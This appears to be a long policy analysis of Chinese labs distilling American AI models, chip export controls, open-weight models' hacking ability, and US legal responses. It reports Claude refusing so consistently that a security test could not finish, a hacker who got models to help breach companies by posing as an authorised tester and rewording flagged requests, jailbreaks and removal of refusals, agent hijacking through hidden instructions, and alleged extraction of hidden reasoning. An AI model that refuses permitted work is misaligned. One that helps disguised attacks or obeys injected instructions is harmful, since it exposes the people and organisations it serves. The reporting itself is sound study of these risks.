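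Copied answers help a strong base model much more than a weak one, and building a strong base model takes a lot of chips, as does the reinforcement learning that follows. The companies' behaviour fits this. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). (SI, short for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI.) Both companies also have the largest totals in Anthropic's September report. If copying had removed their need for chips, they would have had less reason to go abroad for them.

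### Which stages copying shortens

The two arguments mostly concern different stages of a model's development. Pretraining, which builds the base model, takes trillions of tokens of text and many chips working together for weeks or months. Copied outputs are far too few to replace that text, and they don't reduce the computing needed to process it.

Copying saves the most computing power at the start of post-training, when the model learns from worked examples that the lab would otherwise have to produce by trial and error. It saves less in reinforcement learning, because the model still has to make its own attempts. For a run of 20 to 40 million attempts at 10,000 tokens each, the lab has to generate 200 to 400 billion tokens on its own chips.

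Labs also use a lot of computing power to test designs and training methods before they commit to a large run. A rival model's answers may show which skills are worth pursuing, but not which design will train best. Published research is much more helpful for choosing a design.

Finally, developers need chips to serve their users, and according to Mint, this is where the shortage hurt Chinese companies most in 2025. A few days after releasing Kimi K2, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW". Distillation can help by producing smaller models that need fewer chips, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to run the flagship model. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model instead, which may be another reason Chinese labs publish them. Forwarding customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing, also saves chips,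 but it doesn't improve a company's own model unless the company keeps the answers for training.

Producing training data now also takes more chips. Somala argued in *Ban the H20* (March 2025) that reasoning models write much of the material used to train their successors, so chips for running models affect progress as well as sales. If so, the H20 was more dangerous than officials had assumed, and copying outputs replaces a larger share of the work than it did when training was almost entirely pretraining.

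### Moonshot without overseas chips

If its accusers are right, Moonshot needs both American chips and the outputs of American models. In July the White House alleged that it had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* reported that BIS was also investigating whether companies like Moonshot had obtained advanced chips illegally. Moonshot has told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, and China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

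Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that if the company loses all overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, because China doesn't have enough spare capacity to replace it. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

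A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as the last. By Sebastian Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind when it came out. If K4 were also 95 days behind, and Moonshot released nothing in between, the average lag would be 95 days plus half the interval. The average would be about six months with the usual interval and nine months if the releases were a year apart. Updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both figures.

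A full cut-off is the worst case, though. BIS will consider licences case by case. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, but it has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

The same article reports that better defences against distillation have slowed Moonshot too, and that it has begun to distill models from Google and Meta instead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these defences should take effect sooner than the chip rule because they interfere with post-training for the smaller releases. He said the chip rule should mainly hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

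Z.ai's experience only partly fits that division. In November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, but it missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a new flagship with about 3 trillion. That is what one would expect if pretraining were the bottleneck. But one of Reuters' sources said that the delay was partly due to defences against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. A flagship also needs post-training, so its developer can be short of both copied outputs and chips.

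### Have the controls failed?

After R1, many people concluded that the chip controls had failed or even backfired, by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less. The argument returned in October 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found that China's deficit on the LiveBench benchmark had shrunk from 15% earlier in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. It said this raised questions about whether the restrictions were useful (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that controls can't solve the problem, because a Chinese developer had reportedly trained a very capable model on domestic chips, and that they encourage foreign companies to compete with American suppliers.

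Defenders of the controls reply that Chinese models would have improved faster without them. R1 is a poor test of the controls, because DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally, and its founder says it had stockpiled other Nvidia chips before the controls began. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at RAND, told Swanson and Tobin that DeepSeek would "no doubt" have found the model harder to release if the government had restricted the H800 sooner. Anthropic argues that people mistake progress made with copied outputs for proof that innovation can get around the controls.

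There is decent evidence that the controls reduce China's computing power, although nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Suppliers wouldn't have applied to sell 3.4 million chips in about six months if Chinese companies already had all they wanted. Moonshot's expectations suggest that losing such chips would slow it considerably.

The controls explain only part of the American advantage. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected the largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's major companies. American companies would therefore probably have much more computing power even without the controls.

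Chinese progress so far also provides little evidence about what tight controls would do, because Chinese companies were renting, stockpiling and smuggling chips throughout. A critic can fairly answer that real controls always have gaps, and that Washington took three years to address the renting of chips abroad.

Chinese chips may eventually make American chips less important. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors, but Triolo says China still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, while the switch to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to later controls.

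## What copied or fast-following models mean for security

American companies and officials argue that Chinese copying, besides hurting sales, spreads dangerous capabilities sooner, produces models without the originals' safeguards, and helps China's government and armed forces. The best public evidence is about hacking, and most of it compares open-weight models with closed ones, whether or not their developers copied anything.

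### How far behind open models are in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, it reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

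AISI used two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on these. The other is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and 32 steps between the first foothold and the final goal. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on this test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than AISI's headline range suggests. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

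Epoch AI's figure from October is at the top of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the newer GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes its cyber index as a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model builds exploits (code that uses a software flaw to attack a system). Building exploits is difficult, whereas 43 of AISI's 70 short tasks are at the level of a technically minded beginner or someone with one to three years' security experience.

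The measured lag also depends on when models are released. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat them. An open model that falls between February's closed models and April's is matched to February's, which would put GLM-5.3, released in August, six months behind.

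A separate study by Lyptus Research found that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study also found that the hacking tasks leading models can complete, measured by how long they take humans, have doubled in length every 5.7 months since 2024. Together, these figures imply that closed models can complete hacking tasks about twice as long as open models can.

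| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models of early to mid-2025 | Internal tests | Not given | 6 to 10 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models | 291 tasks | Not given | 5.7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
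| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Not given | 6 to 7 months |

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Models earn credit for each stage they reach, from triggering the flaw to taking full control. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never gained full control, while the top American models did so on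 an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven of theirs. NIST, which published the results, concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

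Shen presented these results as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese models. They do show a wide gap, but the testers compared K3 with the very best American models, which they ran without their outer safeguards. K3's 32% is much closer to the 38% that Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, scored when CAISI ran ExploitBench earlier that month. (The two runs aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier one.)

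An attacker who succeeds only once in ten attempts can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. According to AISI, a full-length run on the simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. But real companies have defenders and alarms, so failed attempts could give an attacker away. The test has neither, and its designers built in a working attack path.

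GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap considerably a month later. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference could easily be due to chance. On this measure, an open model had caught up with a closed one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release just over four months earlier.

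Anthropic has an interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but the security company Irregular also found a large improvement. It gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on another of Irregular's tests, in which models look for flaws planted in open-source software. Much of the original code was in GLM-5.3's training data, and the model's recall of it contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores on such tests can therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar programs. Irregular had previously found the same problem with closed models.

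### Safeguards that users can remove

A closed developer guards against misuse by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, monitoring use and banning accounts. Only the tendency to refuse is in the model's weights. A competitor that trains on the model's answers doesn't get the classifiers or the monitoring, and it can remove any refusals from those answers before training.

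Users can alter an open-weight model until it stops refusing harmful requests, even if its developer copied nothing. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 in this way and found that it still did most ordinary tasks. The missing safeguards therefore result mostly from open weights. Copying makes the problem worse only to the extent that it makes the open model more capable or leads the developer to skip refusal training it would otherwise have done.

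How often an unaltered model refuses depends a lot on how the request is worded. CAISI gave 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits and stated no malicious purpose. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work in the joint test either.

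SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so its results don't show whether the answers were correct or useful.

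Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, but the independent results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with its findings.

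Closed models are hardly secure, though. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many requests in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a not very skilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past those objections with milder wording. Uren points out that legitimate security work and crime can look identical if you don't know the user's intent. Still, a closed developer that discovers such a case can ban the account and fix the weakness, while nobody can recall published weights.

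Chinese developers have started to respond to these security risks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, but acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were released.

Moonshot tried a more lasting safeguard with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks. Restoring a skill that a model never learned requires suitable data and more training, while removing a refusal takes little effort. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The effect was modest, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its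 predecessor. Moonshot also kept the model's general programming skill, which is useful for attacks.

Organisations that use these models as agents also risk hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. A report quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. But Chinese and open-weight models don't have to be this vulnerable. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though American models held out longer against attacks that CAISI's software kept refining.

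### Government and military use in China

SCSP found documented government use and research for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect government ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. Most known cases of government agencies adopting these companies' models date from 2025 and 2026, after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

Procurement notices provide some of the clearest evidence. A Reuters investigation in BusinessWorld describes a dozen tenders, all from one year, in which units of China's People's Liberation Army indicated that they used or wanted DeepSeek models. Only one tender mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation had collected the tenders, and Reuters couldn't verify all of them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's defence ministry didn't respond to questions about military use. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in April 2026 that China's military was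 already using AI to increase its combat power, including for targeting and analysing large amounts of data.

These records connect Chinese models to the PLA, but they don't show that the models' useful abilities came from American ones, which research papers come closer to showing. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. In one, members of a unit that may belong to the PLA Rocket Force trained small models to summarise computer code, using the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In another, researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police had an OpenAI model write eight answers to each question, then corrected the weaker ones by hand. A team at the North University of China distilled Claude into a classifier that it suggested for monitoring social media.

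People who work for China's security forces have trained models on the outputs of American models. But these were small projects with narrow aims, and they used models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung argues that slow publication hides more advanced work, which is plausible, and that China has strong reasons to conceal such work.

Some of Cheung's other examples are weaker. One paper is about federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model. Cheung presents it as an effort to hide copying, but its method hides one party's tampering with the shared model. The titles of three other papers in the notes don't match the claims beside them. Cheung concludes that distillation is important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

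China's military also uses distillation in its older sense, to shrink a model. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* reports that China's Academy of Military Sciences used it to run target recognition on tactical equipment in simulated naval operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. The equipment has little processing power, so it needs a smaller model. The larger model from which it is distilled could be Chinese as easily as American.

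The PLA can also benefit from American models without a Chinese company copying them first. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA's intelligence work very likely uses models from Meta and OpenAI directly, alongside those of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Anyone can download open weights, so a military unit could run Kimi K3 without contacting Moonshot. Moonshot's indirect ties are therefore weak evidence either way about whether the PLA uses its models. SCSP has mapped the full route by which an American model's answers could pass through a reseller and a Chinese model into a state system, but it notes that nobody has traced that route for every model.

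### How much of the danger comes from copying

No public test isolates what distillation adds to a dangerous skill. Moonshot's comparison of two versions of K3.1 Pro comes closest, but the company removed cyber data regardless of its source.

K3's results fit scaling01's prediction that models built on copied answers would be weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying explains why K3 did so well on general benchmarks and so poorly on ExploitBench, though Moonshot's priorities could also explain the results. If copying is the reason, the safeguards on American models protect against copying as well as misuse.

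GLM-5.3 is the strongest case on the other side, because Z.ai allegedly had American models solve and grade hacking puzzles before releasing it. GLM-5.2 didn't take full control on any of the ExploitBench flaws in the joint test, but GLM-5.3 did so dozens of times. Even if the allegation is true, Z.ai may also have used reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, which suit that method because a program can check whether an attack worked.

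Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that the earlier GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. US agencies later accused Z.ai of using the same two models. But *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting unpublished flaws that the testers had discovered themselves. Copying Opus 4.6 could hardly explain that result on its own.

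American open-weight models pose some of the same risks. In late 2025, CAISI compared gpt-oss, which OpenAI released that August, with Chinese models on two hacking benchmarks. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored about 50%, ahead of the closed Claude Opus 4 and of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, which both scored 40%. On CVE-Bench, it scored 42%, behind K2 Thinking's 51%. It also had more than 20 times as many downloads in its first month as K2 Thinking. A policy aimed only at Chinese copying would not address the risk from American models. This objection to such a policy is weaker in 2026, because the open-weight models with the strongest hacking skills have since been Chinese.

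Defenders use open models too. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards stopped the leading American models from helping. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's skills can help people secure their systems.

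Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Who is right depends on how fast organisations repair their systems, which varies widely.

### What a few months give defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They had four to five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

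The length of this head start is hard to predict. AISI's estimate of four to seven months measures how long open models took to match earlier frontier models, but defenders need to know how long they will take to match the current ones. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Adding that to AISI's range suggests that open models would need 11 to 14 months to match it, but GLM-5.3 matched it on ExploitBench in only four months. GLM-5.3 may still be behind on Epoch AI's broader index, but an attacker may not need all the skills that the index measures.

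Finding a flaw also protects nobody until the developer fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic notes that much of the real harm comes from publicly known flaws that only some users have patched. A fix can help attackers, since it shows them where the flaw was. In a test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM-5.3 took public security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users and turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Closed models were months ahead, but their lead made no difference here because the open model was good enough for the task.

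Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on securing their own and private systems. Even a small lead can provide some of the time this takes. If a hospital needs nine months to replace its vulnerable equipment, a six-month lag leaves it exposed for three months. If copying has shortened the lag by two months, stopping it would reduce the exposure to one month.

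## What Washington and Beijing have done about it

No American law forbids training one model on another's answers. To stop covert distillation, a company or prosecutor has to challenge a related act, such as the breach of contract, the use of false accounts or the alleged theft of a secret. The US government can also punish a Chinese company without going to court, through sanctions or trade restrictions. It threatened to do so in July 2026, but since then it has responded to copying mainly by publishing accusations and advice.

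### What the law covers

The simplest claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms of service prohibit using its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's are similar, according to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*. To win, Anthropic would have to show that a lab, or someone acting for it, accepted the terms and then trained on Claude's answers. But a contract binds only the people who made it, as Guan notes in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, and a lab that buys other people's Claude conversations from a data vendor hasn't agreed to Anthropic's terms. Federal copyright law can also override a contract that recreates rights Congress chose not to grant. Even if Anthropic won, it would have trouble collecting damages from a company with no American assets.

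Copyright is even less useful. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) points out that it could protect a model's software code, but distillers see only the model's answers. American copyright protects only works with enough human authorship, and in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt generally isn't enough. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the office also rejected the argument that the law should change to counter foreign competition, including distillation.

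The cost of building Claude makes no difference under copyright law. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* cites *Feist v. Rural*, a case about a telephone directory in which the US Supreme Court held that effort alone doesn't earn copyright. Patents don't fit the problem either, because a student model can learn to give similar answers without using any patented method.

A trade-secret claim has a better chance. The developer would have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret and that the distiller got it by improper means. A model's weights should easily meet the first test, but anyone with an account can get the model's ordinary answers. The law also allows reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a lawfully obtained product works.

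Mondaq gives the best reply, which is that the secret is everything the model has learned, and the owner lets people use the model only under controlled conditions. *Compulife v. Newman* offers some precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes that anyone could look up individually, because the defendant had allegedly taken enough of the database to compete. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling helps AI companies much, since the case also involved copied software code. He considers a trade-secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed.

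Sokhansanj allowed for an exception if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic has since supplied some in its September report, which alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek tricked Claude into turning its thinking signatures back into the full text of its reasoning. Anthropic deliberately hides that text, so proving the allegation in court would give it a much stronger claim than it has over ordinary answers.

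The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is probably the best fit for covert distillation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that it covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who misuse access they legitimately have. A customer who distills Claude from an ordinary account therefore breaks Anthropic's terms but generally doesn't break this law.

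That may change if Anthropic bans a customer who then returns under a false name. In *United States v. Cuomo*, another appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public website to get protected records. Using stolen API keys looks quite similar. Proving who was responsible would be difficult, because the reseller often obtains the keys and runs the accounts, and the lab can say it only bought a service.

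Export controls are weakest against ordinary queries. They cover goods, software and technology that go abroad or to foreign persons. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," said Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). BIS, the department's export-control bureau, took much the same view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, but the department took a different view in June 2026.

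### The White House memo

The United States first responded formally on April 23, 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable.

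Lawfare was "sadly, underwhelmed" by these promises. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) defended the vague wording about penalties, because a government that hasn't yet decided on a punishment can offer to drop it if the other side changes its behaviour. Such an offer only works if the other side believes the threat.

The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that included protecting frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

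Trade diplomacy was already complicating the US response. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that Kratsios's memo came shortly before Trump's May trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions. By mid-June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List of foreign organisations to which American suppliers need a licence to send controlled technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that the government had added nobody in any sector to the list since October 2025.

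### Eighteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department took its most drastic step over access to American models on June 12, when it sent the American company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

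The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. It can issue such a letter without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used these letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers. The department had never before used one so broadly.

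The reported reason was hacking, not distillation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. People could then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February, but there was no direct evidence of that.

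The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

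Mayer Brown, a law firm, found both grounds questionable. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. The 2018 law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, which the letter didn't identify. The letter also treated the use of a model through an API as an export, contrary to BIS's three advisory opinions. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

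Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A request to an API comes with an account key and an internet address, which may suggest where users are but don't show their citizenship. Anthropic couldn't use them to tell a German engineer in Texas from an American at the next desk. If a business builds an app on Claude, Anthropic may not know who uses the app.

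On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order, but only for Mythos 5. Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew the order entirely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The withdrawal left open whether the department had the power to issue the order.

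A nationality rule would be even less useful against distillers. Anthropic already refused to serve China, and the operators it accuses got around that by using accounts that appeared to belong to people elsewhere. They could lie about their citizenship just as easily. To enforce such a rule, Anthropic would have to check the citizenship documents of every user, including its business customers' users.

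### From Chengdu to the September advisory

The administration's language became much harsher after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the United States could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies. He also said the government was finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. If he meant deliberate watermarks, they would be good evidence that text from American models had reached the Chinese ones, though some of that text could have come from the open web.

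The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of accessing Fable to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew this.

The June order makes his claim harder to believe, at least as an explanation of K3's abilities. Fable 5 was switched off for about 18 of the 37 days between its release and K3's announcement, which left Moonshot at most 19 days to collect the model's answers and train on them.

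On July 23 Bessent wrote on X that if Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American courts might not agree that covert distillation is ever theft, but neither measure requires a court ruling that it is. Officials can add a company to the Entity List if they consider its activities a threat to national security or foreign policy. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can freeze a foreign company's American assets after declaring an emergency. Both decisions often rely on classified evidence.

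American and Chinese officials also discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to theft. An American official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting in cases of intellectual property theft, but it made no concrete commitments.

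The joint advisory of September 8 went further than the April memo in one respect, by naming six companies. The NSA, CISA and the FBI accused them of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory was modest as policy, since it advised American companies on how to protect their models but imposed no penalties on the Chinese ones. It may prove most useful later, because officials who wanted to impose sanctions could cite its public finding.

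*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the US government hadn't put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In mid-November, the Commerce Department was still referring to statements like Bessent's July warning when Reuters asked it about distillation.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills would create a formal process for punishing distillers. Republican representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In August, Republican senator Bill Hagerty, Democrat Andy Kim and two colleagues introduced a Senate version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act of 2026*.

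Both bills would give the government 180 days to find out who has distilled closed American models without permission and who sold them access. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the distillers, report to Congress and set up a confidential channel for companies to share what they know. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the House version would cost about $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

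The two bills differ on whether penalties are mandatory. Under the House bill, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, and the president could choose whether to freeze its assets. Under the BLADE Act, the government "shall" do both, unless the president certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest and waives the penalties. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) describes the bill as authorising these penalties, but without a waiver the bill would require them.

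Just Security prefers the House approach because mandatory penalties leave less room to bargain. The waiver restores some of that room, though a president who used it would have to defend the decision to Congress.

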